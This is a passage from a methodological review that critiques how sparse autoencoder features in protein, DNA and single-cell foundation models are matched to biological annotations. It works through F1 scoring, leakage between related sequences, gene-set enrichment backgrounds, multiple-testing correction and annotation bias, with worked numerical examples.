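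### Selection, and relatives in both halves

For each layer, Simon and Zou compared 10,240 features with 433 concepts at five thresholds (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 of the feature's maximum), which gave about 22 million F1 scores. They kept the score at the best threshold for each feature-concept pair. They had also trained 20 SAEs per layer and chosen the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot on part of the data. With this many attempts, some high scores will occur by chance.

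To filter out chance matches, Simon and Zou split their Swiss-Prot proteins at random, searched for matches in one half and checked them in the other. A calculation with invented numbers shows how well this can work. Suppose a concept has 11 annotated domains in each half, about the fewest that Simon and Zou allowed, and 1,000 features each have a precision of 0.5 and a 20% chance of being active in any one domain. To get an F1 above 0.5, a feature has to be active in at least six of the 11 domains. About 12 of the 1,000 features will do this by luck in the first half. Each of those 12 has about a 1% chance of doing it again in the second half, so most likely none will pass both.

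Simon and Zou don't say whether they reused the threshold from the first half or picked the best one again on the second half. Picking again would raise the test scores, though probably not by much.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the two halves are independent, which a random split of Swiss-Prot doesn't ensure. If the sample contains ten close relatives, the chance that all of them land in the same half is 1 in 512, so nearly every sizeable family has members in both. A feature that is active in six of the 11 domains because of some quirk of their shared sequence will also be active in their relatives in the other half, and the match will pass the test. This barely affects the claim that the feature coincides with the annotation in Swiss-Prot, but it means the test provides little evidence about families absent from the search data.

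The usual remedy is to group similar sequences and put each whole group on one side of the train-test split, which *From conservation scores to language models* calls the gold standard for machine learning in biology. In *G4SAINT enables interpretable prediction of RNA G-quadruplex binding proteins*, Weng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did this with human proteins grouped at 40% sequence identity, and also left the test proteins out of SAE training.

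Splitting by group would also help show whether the feature does better than an ordinary sequence search, which F1 does not measure. In their PREreview of Simon and Zou's preprint, reviewers noted that BLAST, the standard tool for finding similar sequences, could probably transfer many of the same annotations between related sequences.

### The same scoring on DNA

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the third layer of HyenaDNA, a small model trained on the human genome. They compared the features with transcription factor binding sites along chromosome 14, using a single threshold of 0.15. Fixing the threshold in advance removes one of the choices that can inflate a score. Some features matched a single base, such as feature 357, which matched cytosine. Others matched the binding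 sites of particular transcription factors, with fairly high precision but variable recall.

The binding sites came from JASPAR, a database of the short sequence patterns that transcription factors prefer. Its genome-wide maps show where the DNA resembles such a pattern, and Guan and colleagues filtered the sites by the strength of the resemblance. Because the maps are computed from the sequence rather than from observed binding in cells, a match shows that the feature responds to roughly the same pattern as JASPAR's formula. In a living cell, most places that fit such a pattern have no transcription factor bound to them.

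### Starting from the concept

Simon and Zou scored every feature against every concept. Brixi and colleagues went the other way with Evo 2: they chose a concept that a DNA model ought to represent, such as coding sequence, and looked for the features that go with it. They call this contrastive feature search. In its simplest form, researchers average the SAE's feature vector over all bases inside the annotated regions, average it again over bases outside, and subtract:

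$$\Delta_j=\frac{1}{|\text{in}|}\sum_{i\in\text{in}}f_{ij}-\frac{1}{|\text{out}|}\sum_{i\in\text{out}}f_{ij}$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the activation of feature $j$ at base $i$. Researchers take the features with the largest $\Delta_j$ as candidates, then inspect and score them.

The most active features inside a coding region may have nothing to do with coding. In bacterial DNA, for example, one of them might mark bacterial DNA in general. Subtracting each feature's activity outside the region cancels out such a feature, because it is about equally active in both places. Any feature whose activity differs between the two remains, whether or not it represents the concept of interest.

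Base composition is a common example. Coding regions in human DNA tend to contain more G and C than the DNA around them. Suppose half the bases in a sample are coding, and G and C make up 60% of the coding half and 40% of the rest. Feature A is a true coding feature, active with a strength of 2 on only 5% of coding bases and nowhere else. Feature B is active with a strength of 1 on every G and C. Feature C is active everywhere with a strength of 3. The weighted sum in the table is a variant of the search that Brixi and colleagues used for genes.

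| Feature | Mean inside | Mean outside | Difference | Weighted sum | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: coding | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B: any G or C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| C: everywhere | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | −6.00 | 0.67 |

The subtraction removes feature C, which is on everywhere, but it ranks feature B, the G-and-C feature, above feature A, the coding feature. Scoring by F1 is worse because it ranks feature C first. This is partly because the sample is gene-rich. Only 1% to 2% of the human genome is coding, and at 1.5% the F1 of feature B falls to about 0.04, while that of feature A stays at 0.10. A researcher using F1 would therefore choose the correct feature on whole chromosomes but not on gene-rich excerpts.

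For exons (the parts of a gene that remain in the final RNA) and introns (the parts that the cell cuts out), Brixi and colleagues ranked features by

$$\sum_i f_i\,(4m_i-3)$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if base $i$ has the annotation and 0 if it doesn't. Activity inside the region counts once, and activity outside counts against the feature three times over. In the example, this puts the coding feature first. A stronger confounder would still get through. A feature that responds to long GC-rich stretches and is active on 60% of coding bases but only 15% of the others would have a weighted sum of 0.15, again ahead of the true coding feature.

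Weng and colleagues used contrastive search on ESM-2 to find features for five families of RNA-binding domain. They ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the typical spread of the values, and added a significance test. Cohen's d prevents a feature from ranking first merely because its activations are large, but it doesn't correct for confounding either. In the example, it is 0.41 for the G-and-C feature and 0.32 for the coding feature. A significance test doesn't correct for confounding because the difference in G and C content is real.

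It helps to compare sequences that differ in little except the concept. To find the frameshift feature mentioned earlier, Brixi and colleagues introduced mutations into human genes and compared each mutated sequence with its original, so that base composition was almost the same in both. For each type of mutation, they listed the 20 features whose activity changed most. They kept the features on both the frameshift and premature stop lists, then dropped any that also responded to milder mutations that swap one base for another. This left three features, from which they chose number 24278.

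Their searches for protein structure had no such pairing. To find features for helices and strands, they correlated activations along *E. coli* genes with the structure of the encoded proteins and took the feature that correlated best with each. Helices and strands favour different amino acids, so the DNA that encodes them also differs. A feature that responds to the codons for valine and isoleucine, which are common in strands, would correlate with strands even if it did not represent structure. AlphaFold predicted the structures, so the labels depend on two models agreeing.

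### Scoring the features that the search finds

Brixi and colleagues searched for gene features in 50 exon-rich segments of human chromosome 1, took the top 20 for each concept, and picked the most consistent one by eye. They scored the selected features on 1,000 human genes with at least five exons, counting any activation above zero as "on". The selected features mark coding sequence (feature 15680), introns (28339), the start of an exon (1050) and its last base (25666).

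The search for exon-start features used the first 50 bases of each exon, but feature 1050 was scored against only the first 25 because it tends to be active there. For a feature active on exactly those 25 bases, shortening the window raises recall from 0.5 to 1 and F1 from 0.67 to 1. Using some such window is reasonable because Evo 2 reads DNA in only one direction. But the 25-base length was chosen to suit the feature, so the score partly measures how well the window was fitted.

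The test for the frameshift feature was also lenient. Brixi and colleagues counted the feature as correct if it was active anywhere in the 100 bases after the mutation. A feature active on a random 1% of bases would pass 63% of the time, so the frameshift feature's recall means little unless the feature stays inactive after harmless mutations.

F1 is a poor guide to how well a feature detects introns, because introns make up more than nine tenths of a typical human gene. A feature active at every base would score about 0.95 on a sample of whole genes. A much lower F1 would be more impressive for coding sequence, which makes up a small part of the same genes.

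For transcription factors, Brixi and colleagues again started from the features. They ran 1,000 human promoters (the stretches just before genes) through the model and cut out 31 bases around each position where a feature was active. They tabulated how often each base occurs at each position in these windows, kept the features with the sharpest patterns, and compared the patterns with those of known human transcription factors. Several looked very similar. The comparison shows what the DNA looks like where a feature is active, which is a kind of precision, but not how many occurrences of the pattern the feature misses.

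### Wider tests on genomes

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers far more concepts. It compared SAE features of Evo 2 with the model's raw embeddings on 55 evaluations based on human genome annotations. The SAE features did better on 42 of them (76%), and on 26 of these they had an F1 above 0.7. A feature that is always on would reach 0.7 only if the annotation covered at least 54% of the test bases, so an F1 above 0.7 is a strong result for most kinds of annotation. The SAE features gave no improvement on the other 13 evaluations. Some concepts may already lie along single embedding dimensions, or the SAE may have split them among several features or lost them in its reconstruction error.

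The number of concepts an SAE recovers also depends on how researchers train it. Features from the intermediate layers did best in the benchmark, and SAEs trained on several species and on longer stretches of DNA recovered human annotations better. A concept with no matching feature in one SAE may therefore still be present in Evo 2.

*Decode-gLM*, a preprint on another DNA model called Nucleotide Transformer, reports features for more than 100 kinds of annotation. One of these annotations was the cytomegalovirus enhancer, a stretch of viral DNA that strongly boosts gene activity. The match was unexpected because the training data excluded viral genomes, but it was correct. The researchers found that the model had learned the sequence from viral DNA that contaminated the reference databases.

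## Gene-set enrichment tests for features

A feature from a single-cell model gives a list of genes rather than marked positions in a sequence, so researchers test whether the list contains more genes from a known set, such as those involved in cell division, than expected by chance. Biologists have long used this test, called gene-set enrichment, to interpret gene lists from experiments, and they know its weaknesses well.

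### From activations to a list of genes

For each feature, Kendiukhov averaged its activation on each gene and kept the 20 genes with the highest averages. For feature 1573 in Geneformer's first layer, the top genes include MKI67, CENPF, TOP2A, CDK1 and AURKB. All five are typical of dividing cells, and the feature is labeled "mitosis / chromosome segregation".

The list leaves out much of the information in the SAE's activations. A feature that is active on CDK1 only in dividing cells can produce the same list as one that is active on CDK1 in every cell, because averaging across cells removes the difference. The fixed length also suits some features poorly. If a feature has an activation of 10 on one gene and 1 on 19 others, the test counts all 20 equally.

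*SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026), a project report on another single-cell model, describes a way to set the length separately for each feature. It uses the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR}_i=\frac{\left(\sum_j F_{ij}^2\right)^2}{\sum_j F_{ij}^4}$$

where $F_{ij}$ is the mean activation of feature $i$ on gene $j$. If a feature is equally active on 20 genes, the ratio is 20. For the lopsided feature above, it is $119^2/10{,}019\approx1.4$, so the list would hold only one or two genes. The median across 5,120 features was about 25 genes, which suggests that 20 is a sensible length for a typical feature. But some features had a ratio near one and others had a ratio in the thousands.

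### Fisher's exact test

The test compares the list with random draws from a background set, which should contain every gene that could have entered the list. Suppose the background has $N$ genes, of which $K$ belong to a certain term (a named gene set). If we draw $n$ genes at random, the probability that at least $k$ of them belong to the term is

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{\min(n,K)}\frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

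The numerator counts the lists with exactly $i$ genes from the term and $n-i$ from the rest of the background. The denominator counts all possible lists of $n$ genes. Their ratio is the hypergeometric probability of $i$, and the sum is the p-value of a one-sided Fisher's exact test.

Suppose 3 of a feature's 20 genes belong to a term with 200 genes, and the background has 20,000 genes. The term covers 1% of the background, so a random list of 20 genes would contain 0.2 of the term's genes on average. The chance that it would contain three or more is about 0.001.

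Now suppose that the cells in the study express only 4,000 genes, including all 200 in the term. Unexpressed genes never reach the model, so they could not have entered the list. The term covers 5% of the expressed genes, so a random list would contain one gene from the term on average, and the chance of three or more is about 0.075. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the feature gets the label with the first background but not the second.

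The table extends the example to two more backgrounds, again assuming that each contains all 200 genes.

| Background | Genes | Share in the term | Expected in a list of 20 | p-value for 3 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scGPT's full vocabulary | 60,700 | 0.33% | 0.07 | 0.00004 |
| Roughly Geneformer's vocabulary | 20,000 | 1% | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Genes found anywhere in a sample (invented) | 8,000 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 0.013 |
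| Genes the cells express (invented) | 4,000 | 5% | 1 | 0.075 |

The p-value changes by a factor of almost 2,000, although the feature, its gene list and the term stay the same. A stronger match is more likely to stay significant when the background changes. If 8 of the 20 genes belonged to the term, the p-value would be about 0.000003 even with the smallest background.

### Choosing the background

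Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher (2015), in *Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data*, give three reasons why a background of all genes is usually wrong. A measuring technology may cover some kinds of gene better than others, it may detect some of the genes it covers less reliably, and each tissue expresses its own specialised selection of genes. One of their examples is a study that reported changes in oxidative and protein metabolism in human muscle after bed rest. Muscle expresses many genes for both, so a list of muscle genes would tend to appear enriched for these terms even if bed rest had changed nothing.

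All three problems have counterparts in single-cell models. The vocabulary determines which genes the model can take in. The limit on input length removes genes with low expression or low rank. In Kendiukhov's analysis, scGPT received at most 1,200 genes per cell. The choice of cells largely determines which of the remaining genes appear. Kendiukhov's K562 cells averaged 2,028 genes each, a tenth of Geneformer's vocabulary, although all 2,000 cells together must include more.

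Timmons and colleagues recommend a background of genes that the tissue expressed and the experiment could reliably detect. In their experience, this correction tends to weaken or remove the significance of terms. For an SAE, a comparable background would be the genes that appeared in the model's input often enough to have a reliable average activation.

Kendiukhov does not state which background the atlas used. If it was the whole genome or Geneformer's vocabulary, terms for processes common in K562 cells, such as cell division and protein synthesis, were more likely to test as enriched on every list.

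### Correcting for thousands of terms

A feature's list goes through the test once for every term, and the databases hold thousands of terms. With 5,000 terms and a threshold of 0.05, a random list could match up to 250 of them by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false matches among those reported. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $i$ for which

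$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{m}\,\alpha$$

It then accepts the terms with the $i$ smallest p-values. Kendiukhov set $\alpha$ to 0.05, so on average no more than about 5% of the accepted matches should be false if the p-values are right.

Whether a term passes depends on how many others have low p-values. With 5,000 terms, a term needs a p-value of 0.00001 or less if no other term comes close. Suppose that four of a feature's 20 genes belong to a term covering 1% of the background, which gives a p-value of about 0.00004. The term fails by itself, but if four more terms have p-values at least as low, all five pass, because the threshold for the fifth is 0.00005. Terms in the Gene Ontology overlap heavily, and the same four genes may belong to "cell cycle", "mitotic cell cycle" and several narrower terms. A process that the ontology divides into many terms therefore has a better chance of passing than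 one it covers with a single term.

Kendiukhov also doesn't specify which tests the multiple-testing correction covers together, which affects how likely a random gene list is to get a label. If the correction ran separately for each feature, the chance would be at most about 5%. If it ran separately for each feature in each of the five databases, the chance could be as high as 23%.

Researchers can also pool the tests from all the features, but then the 5% false discovery rate applies to pairs of a feature and a term. Kendiukhov reports 336,067 significant pairs for Geneformer, so about 16,800 could be false. If each false pair were the only match for its feature, 39% of the labelled features would have only a false label. The true share would probably be much lower, because terms overlap and false matches therefore cluster on the same features.

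### How many features have a term

In the atlas, 43,241 of Geneformer's 82,525 features (52.4%) have at least one significant term. For scGPT, it is 7,595 of 24,527 (31.0%).

The Geneformer rate starts at 58.6% in the first layer, falls to 45.4% in layer 8 (counting from zero), recovers to 56.2% in layer 11 and ends at 47.0%. Kendiukhov describes this as a U-shaped profile and suggests that the middle layers perform more abstract computations, which are harder to match to a single term. With about 4,600 features per layer, a dip of 13 percentage points is too large to be sampling noise, but the dip could also occur because features in the middle layers favour genes with fewer database records. The scGPT rates rise and fall between 28.7% and 33.9% from layer to layer, so I see little support for Kendiukhov's view that scGPT has a weaker version of the same pattern.

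The gap between the two models is also hard to interpret. Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT spreads information more evenly across its features because it takes in expression values rather than ranks. But the features also come from different cells, a dividing cancer line for Geneformer and normal tissues for scGPT. In addition, scGPT's vocabulary of about 60,700 genes must include many that don't code for proteins, and these have few Gene Ontology records. If a feature's gene list includes such genes, fewer genes on the list could match a term.

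Neither rate has a baseline, because Kendiukhov did not report how often lists of 20 random genes from the same cells would get a label. This could happen often if the background is too broad. Suppose a term covers 1% of the background but 5% of the genes the cells express. A list of 20 random expressed genes has a 1.6% chance of containing at least four genes from that term, which gives a p-value below 0.00005 against the background. With 30 such terms, 38% of random lists would match at least one, if we treat the terms as independent.

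Some results in the atlas suggest that the background can't explain all the labels. Kendiukhov tracked features from the first layer through the later ones and found that 98.2% had a similar feature in three layers at most. Of these, 59.6% had a label. The remaining 1.8%, about 80 features, lasted for four to ten layers, and only 3.7% of them had a label. If almost any list of K562 genes could get a label, more of these longer-lasting features should have had one. They may just tend to involve genes with few records, though, so this comparison can't replace a proper control.

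A control for the enrichment test would use random gene lists, matched to the feature's own genes on how often they appear in the input and how strongly the cells express them. Researchers would run these lists through the same test and report the share that get a label. Matching matters because highly expressed genes tend to have more database records.

### A comparison with neurons and ICA

*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* compares SAE features from AIDO.Cell with the model's raw activations at the same layer, though not with random gene lists. About 64% of the SAE features had a significant Gene Ontology term, compared with about 34% for the raw activations. This is more informative than the 64% alone because both figures come from the same model and the same blood cells. It also shows that about a third of neurons can get a label even though they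 are supposed to mix unrelated concepts.

The project report also compared how specific the terms were. It used information content, which is usually defined as

$$\mathrm{IC}(t)=-\log_2\frac{K_t}{N}$$

where $K_t$ is the number of genes in term $t$. A term that covers half of all genes has an information content of 1 bit, while one that covers 1% has 6.6 bits. Judged by the most specific term of each feature, SAE features did better than neurons. But independent component analysis (ICA), an older method that looks for statistically independent directions, did about as well as the SAE. The specific terms therefore show that AIDO.Cell's activations contain this biology, but they give no reason to prefer the SAE's features to ICA's components. Taking the most specific term also favours features with many terms, since each extra term is another chance of a high score.

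Two random lists of 25 genes from a pool of 10,000 would share no genes 94% of the time, so the report's finding that 93% of feature pairs share no top genes is weak evidence for its conclusion that the dictionary covers distinct concepts. The report also groups features whose gene lists overlap and finds that features in the same group have similar Gene Ontology terms. Since the terms come from the gene lists, this would happen even if the groups had no biological meaning.

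### Weak matches and multiple terms

The criterion "at least one significant term" treats a feature with 3 matching genes out of 20 the same as one with 18, even though the label does not apply to the first feature's other 17 genes. If the term is small, two matching genes might be enough to label a feature. With a background of 20,000 genes, two matches to a ten-gene term give a p-value of about 0.00004. The number of matching genes should therefore appear next to every label.

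The test also doesn't measure recall. If a feature's top genes include 15 of the 200 genes in a term, the result is the same whether the feature is active on all of the other 185 or none. A feature for one protein complex involved in cell division could therefore get the label "cell cycle".

Most labelled features match several terms. In Geneformer, the 336,067 feature–term pairs average about eight per labelled feature. The terms are often near-synonyms. Feature 1573, the mitosis feature, has matches in the Gene Ontology, KEGG, Reactome and STRING. These matches are weaker evidence than four independent confirmations, because all four tests use the same 20 genes and the databases draw on much of the same research. In other cases the terms may be unrelated. If five of a feature's genes belong to a protein-folding term and five others to an immune term, both terms can be significant, and the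 label depends on which one a researcher picks.

Feature 1116 in the first layer shows how an enriched term can mislead. It is labelled "B cell activation", but the SAE was trained on K562 cells, which belong to a different branch of blood-cell development from B cells. Its top 20 genes include ARL6IP4, SQSTM1 and JAK1. JAK1 takes part in signalling in many kinds of cell, and SQSTM1 helps cells break down damaged components. Some of the other 17 may be more specific to B cells, but a feature for general signalling genes could easily get this label because B cells use those genes too.

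### Features of whole cells

*Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024), an early study of SAEs for gene expression, shows how quickly the number of terms can grow. Schuster mainly studied multiDGD, a model that represents each cell as a vector of only 20 numbers. An SAE with 10,000 features, trained on multiDGD's representations of human bone marrow cells, had 5,318 active features.

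These features have one activation per cell, not per gene, so they do not rank genes directly. Schuster's automated pipeline, scFeatureLens, compares the 1% of cells where a feature is most active with up to 1,000 cells where it is inactive. It looks for genes whose predicted expression differs between the two groups, then tests those genes for enrichment. Schuster used the 13,431 genes in the dataset as the background and tested only terms containing 20 to 500 of them.

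The pipeline found terms for 82% of the active features, with an average of 95.5 terms each, which is too many to serve as a label. More than 2,500 features shared the most common term, and the terms that recurred most were broad ones about immune responses and signalling. The lists are long partly because the pipeline kept every term with a p-value below 0.01 instead of limiting the false discovery rate. It found 2,499 different terms, so it must have tested at least that many for each feature, and about 25 per feature could pass by chance.

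The comparison between cells probably contributes too, because cells with high and low activation often belong to different cell types, which differ in hundreds of genes. Many features could therefore get the same immune terms because bone marrow contains immune cells. Schuster analysed one feature related to red blood cells by hand. Raising it to its maximum in four cell types gave a different gene list and different terms for each, although their functions overlapped.

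Schuster repeated the automated analysis on Geneformer's representations of the same cells. All 2,499 terms appeared again, along with 97 new ones. But when Schuster paired the features of the two models by their terms, the average similarity was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two models thus produced almost the same overall list of terms from quite different features. The list may reflect the bone marrow data and the Gene Ontology more than anything particular to either model.

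### Features of whole proteins

Enrichment also works for protein models if each feature has one activation per protein. Gujral and colleagues trained SAEs on ESM-2's representations of both whole proteins and single residues. They found that many of the whole-protein features were closely associated with Gene Ontology terms, both broad and narrow. The most frequently encoded functions included several metabolic and biosynthetic processes, according to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*.

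The enrichment test assumes that each protein is an independent draw, so close relatives among a feature's top proteins can make the evidence look far stronger than it is. If the top 20 proteins are all versions of one bacterial enzyme and share an annotation term that covers 1% of proteins, the nominal p-value is $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$. Counting them as a single observation would give a p-value of 0.01. Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping only one protein from each group of relatives.

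Genes in a single-cell list aren't independent, because cells switch on many genes in groups, and the genes in a group often take part in the same process. A feature that only reflects which genes' expression rises and falls together will therefore tend to match an annotation term. The match may be biologically correct, but it doesn't show that the model represents how the process works or which genes control it.

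### Enrichment for cell types

Kendiukhov also tested whether features were more active in some cell types than in others, using the 3,000 normal cells of 56 types from the scGPT analysis. In layer 7 of scGPT, 2,028 of the 2,048 features (99.0%) were enriched for at least one cell type, and other layers gave similar results. Only 32.4% of the features in layer 7 had a significant gene-set term.

A test that 99% of features pass provides very little information about any one of them. A feature passes if it is significantly enriched in at least one of the 56 cell types, and most genes differ in expression between at least some of those types. If a feature is active on a gene that only kidney cells express, it will be more active in kidney cells, even if the model has learned nothing about kidneys. Kendiukhov interprets the high pass rate as a sign that the features cover the full range of cell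 identities, but it could also result from these differences in gene expression.

The amount of data may also make tiny differences statistically significant. Kendiukhov doesn't say whether the test counted cells or individual positions, of which there were about 3.6 million. At each position, 32 of 2,048 features are active, so an average feature is active at 1.6% of positions. A cell type with an average share of the data would have about 64,000 positions, with the feature active at roughly 1,000 of them. If the test counted positions, a 10% excess would give a p-value below 0.001. Positions in the same cell aren't independent, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence.

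Technical differences between samples can produce the same result. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports that features of scGPT and another model, scFoundation, reflect technical as well as biological signals. If most cells of one type came from a single donor or laboratory batch, a feature for that donor or batch would look like a feature for the cell type.

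A stricter definition separates features much better. Schuster called a feature "local" only if its activation was significantly higher in one cell type than in all the others. This definition was met by 908 of the 5,318 active features (17%) for multiDGD and 409 of 7,073 (6%) for Geneformer.

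## How uneven annotation biases feature labels

Whether a feature gets a label depends partly on how much biologists have recorded about its genes or proteins. Some human genes are annotated with hundreds of Gene Ontology terms and others with none, so two features that pick out equally coherent groups of genes can have very different chances of matching a term. Biologists had measured this unevenness and worked out much of its effect on statistical tests years before anyone trained an SAE on a biological model.

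### How uneven the records are

Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, used the Gini coefficient, which economists apply to incomes. For $n$ genes, where gene $i$ has $x_i$ annotations, it is

$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|x_i-x_j|}{2n\sum_i x_i}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if every gene has the same number of annotations and approaches 1 if a single gene has them all. For human genes in the Gene Ontology, it rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017. In 2017, annotated genes had about 11 annotations each on average, and two chosen at random would differ by about ten on average. The distribution was more even in Reactome (0.33) and less even in the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures (0.68).

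The rise depends on leaving out genes with no annotations, as Haynes and colleagues did. About 11,000 of some 20,700 protein-coding genes had none in 2001, compared with about 3,400 in 2017. If we include these genes as zeros, the coefficient falls between those years, from about 0.65 to about 0.56. More genes now have some annotation, but the gaps among annotated genes have widened. The figures that include unannotated genes matter more for SAEs, because those genes can also appear in a feature's list.

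Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, found that 16% of human protein-coding genes had 58% of the annotations in 2015, and about a third had none. These figures exclude annotations that software assigned without a curator's judgement. With those included, 27% of genes had 69% of the annotations. The well-annotated genes also had more specific terms, so they can match narrow labels as well as broad ones.

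Annotation has remained about as uneven since. Ryan, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era*, counted terms in a Gene Ontology release from October 2024. The signalling gene TGFB1 had more than 1,000 terms, C6orf62 had two, and 611 protein-coding genes had none, even counting annotations assigned by software. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, followed experimental annotations from 2013 to 2022 and found no notable fall in inequality, with Gini coefficients between 0.4 and 0.65 depending on the measure. For 36% of the proteins with an experimentally determined molecular function, the only one on record was "protein binding", which is almost uninformative. Among proteins that already had experimental annotations by 2013, however, the coefficient for information about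 molecular function fell from 0.59 to 0.51.

The number of records about a gene reflects how much attention researchers have given it, which is a poor guide to its importance. Haynes and colleagues compared publications about gene–disease pairs with expression data from 104 conditions. The number of publications about a pair did not correlate with how clearly the gene's expression changed in the disease (−0.003). A gene can matter in a disease without a change in expression, as BRCA1 does in breast cancer, but the lack of correlation is still striking. Phan and colleagues found that attention also persists, with a protein's share of the literature in 2013 closely predicting its gain over the next nine years (rank correlation 0.94).

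Large experiments distort the records in a different way. Schnoes, Ream and colleagues (2013) report in *Biases in the Experimental Annotations of Protein Function* that 108 articles, 0.14% of the total, supplied annotations for 25% of the proteins with experimental evidence. More than half of the terms from these articles gave a protein's location in the cell, and only 5% gave its molecular function. About 35% of the human proteins with experimental annotations had them only from such studies. Phan and colleagues report that by the end of 2022 curators had removed most of the human biological-process annotations that came from large experiments, leaving only three proteins that depended on them. Kendiukhov's atlas used only the biological-process part of the Gene Ontology, so large experiments probably had little effect on its labels if the atlas used a recent release.

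### Why well-studied genes attract labels

A gene with many annotations can contribute to many enriched terms. Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, studied this effect in gene function prediction, where researchers assign a gene the functions of the genes it interacts with or resembles. They gave each gene $g$ a multifunctionality score,

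$$M(g)=\sum_{i\,:\,g\in T_i}\frac{1}{n_i^{\text{in}}\,n_i^{\text{out}}}$$

where the sum covers every Gene Ontology term $T_i$ that includes the gene, and $n_i^{\text{in}}$ and $n_i^{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of genes inside and outside the term. Ranking genes by this score is similar to ranking them by their number of terms.

Gillis and Pavlidis then used this one ranking to predict the members of 10,127 terms. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member ranks above a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The single ranking had a mean AUC of 0.90. As they point out, this is circular, because the ranking comes from the same annotations it predicts. But real data partly reproduce the result. In a protein interaction network, ranking genes by their number of partners gave a mean AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.70 for an algorithm that also used the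 partners' identities. Genes with more co-expression partners also tended to have more terms (rank correlation 0.28), which is relevant to single-cell models because they learn from co-expression.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect on feature labels could be. Suppose a term covers 1% of genes, and 58% of those genes are among the best-annotated 16% of all genes, the same share Tomczak and colleagues found for annotations in general. The table gives the chance that a random list of 20 genes contains at least four of the term's genes. The ordinary enrichment test would give an overlap of four a p-value of about 0.00004.

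| Source of the 20 random genes | Chance that a gene is in the term | Members expected | Chance of at least four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-annotated 16% of genes | 3.6% | 0.73 | 0.005 |
| All genes | 1% | 0.2 | 0.00004 |
| Other 84% of genes | 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.000003 |

The test uses the same probability, calculated across all genes, for every list. With 1,000 such terms, a random list of well-annotated genes would reach that p-value for about five of them on average. A random list of the other genes would almost never reach it for any term. An SAE whose features were random groups of genes would therefore still have some labelled features, mostly those with well-annotated genes.

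Feature 2829 in Geneformer's first layer, one of the examples in Kendiukhov's atlas, shows where this may matter. It is labeled "MAPK/TGFβ signaling" and matches terms in all five databases. Its top 20 genes include TGFB1, the gene with more than 1,000 terms, which Gillis and Pavlidis also name among the most multifunctional human genes. For any of TGFB1's terms that covers 1% of genes, only three of the feature's other 19 genes need to have the term for the total to reach four. That is about 20 times as likely by chance as finding four among 20 genes. The label may well be right, but the large number of matches is weaker evidence for it than it appears.

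Labels that arise this way are often accurate but uninformative. In *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks*, Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues (2012) note that methods that assign new functions to well-annotated genes will usually be correct, because a gene with many functions is more likely to have any given one. Similarly, the label "signalling" may be true of all of a feature's genes even if it doesn't distinguish them from other genes.

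The genes a cell expresses may also be better annotated than average, but the evidence is indirect. Timmons and colleagues show that the genes expressed in a tissue are skewed towards certain functions, but they don't measure whether those genes have more annotations overall. Their closest evidence is that one widely used microarray, a chip that measures the expression of a chosen set of genes, had disproportionately many genes with the annotation "mutagenesis site". A gene gets this annotation only if someone has altered its protein and reported the effect, so the genes on that chip were better studied than average. If highly expressed genes are also better studied, features that favour them will get more labels for that reason alone.

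### Genes and proteins with few records

The standard enrichment test counts an unannotated gene as a non-member of every term. Suppose eight of a feature's 20 genes take part in a process, but the database records only three of them. Three matches out of 20 are often too few to remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Some enrichment tools drop unannotated genes from both the feature's gene list and the background. This avoids counting them as non-members, but the label then describes only the genes that biologists have studied.

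Missing database records lower the measured precision of protein features. If a feature is active at every real site of some kind and nowhere else, its precision equals the fraction of those sites that the database records. If that fraction is below a third, as may happen for a little-studied motif, the feature fails Simon and Zou's F1 threshold and counts as having no match.

Simon and Zou found examples of missing annotations. Besides the Nudix feature, they describe feature 436, which is active across about 80 residues in the peptidase S1 domain, found in many protein-cutting enzymes. It was also active on a protein that has this annotation in InterPro but not in Swiss-Prot. But they found these cases among features that already matched a concept well. If most of a concept's sites are not annotated, its feature won't reach the threshold, and nobody will think to look for missing annotations.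 Simon and Zou also tested only concepts with more than 10 domains or 1,500 residues in half of their data, so a rarely annotated function could not become a label.

### Labels that change with the database release

Updates to a database can change a feature's label even if the model and the SAE stay the same. Tomczak and colleagues measured this effect by testing fixed gene lists from 92 diseases against yearly releases of the Gene Ontology. They compared each set of enriched terms with the set from March 2015, dividing the number of shared terms by the total number of distinct terms across the two sets. When they kept the ontology at its 2015 version and changed only the annotations, the median overlap was at most 0.1 for every year up to 2010, so a researcher in 2010 would have found almost entirely different terms for the same genes than a researcher in 2015.

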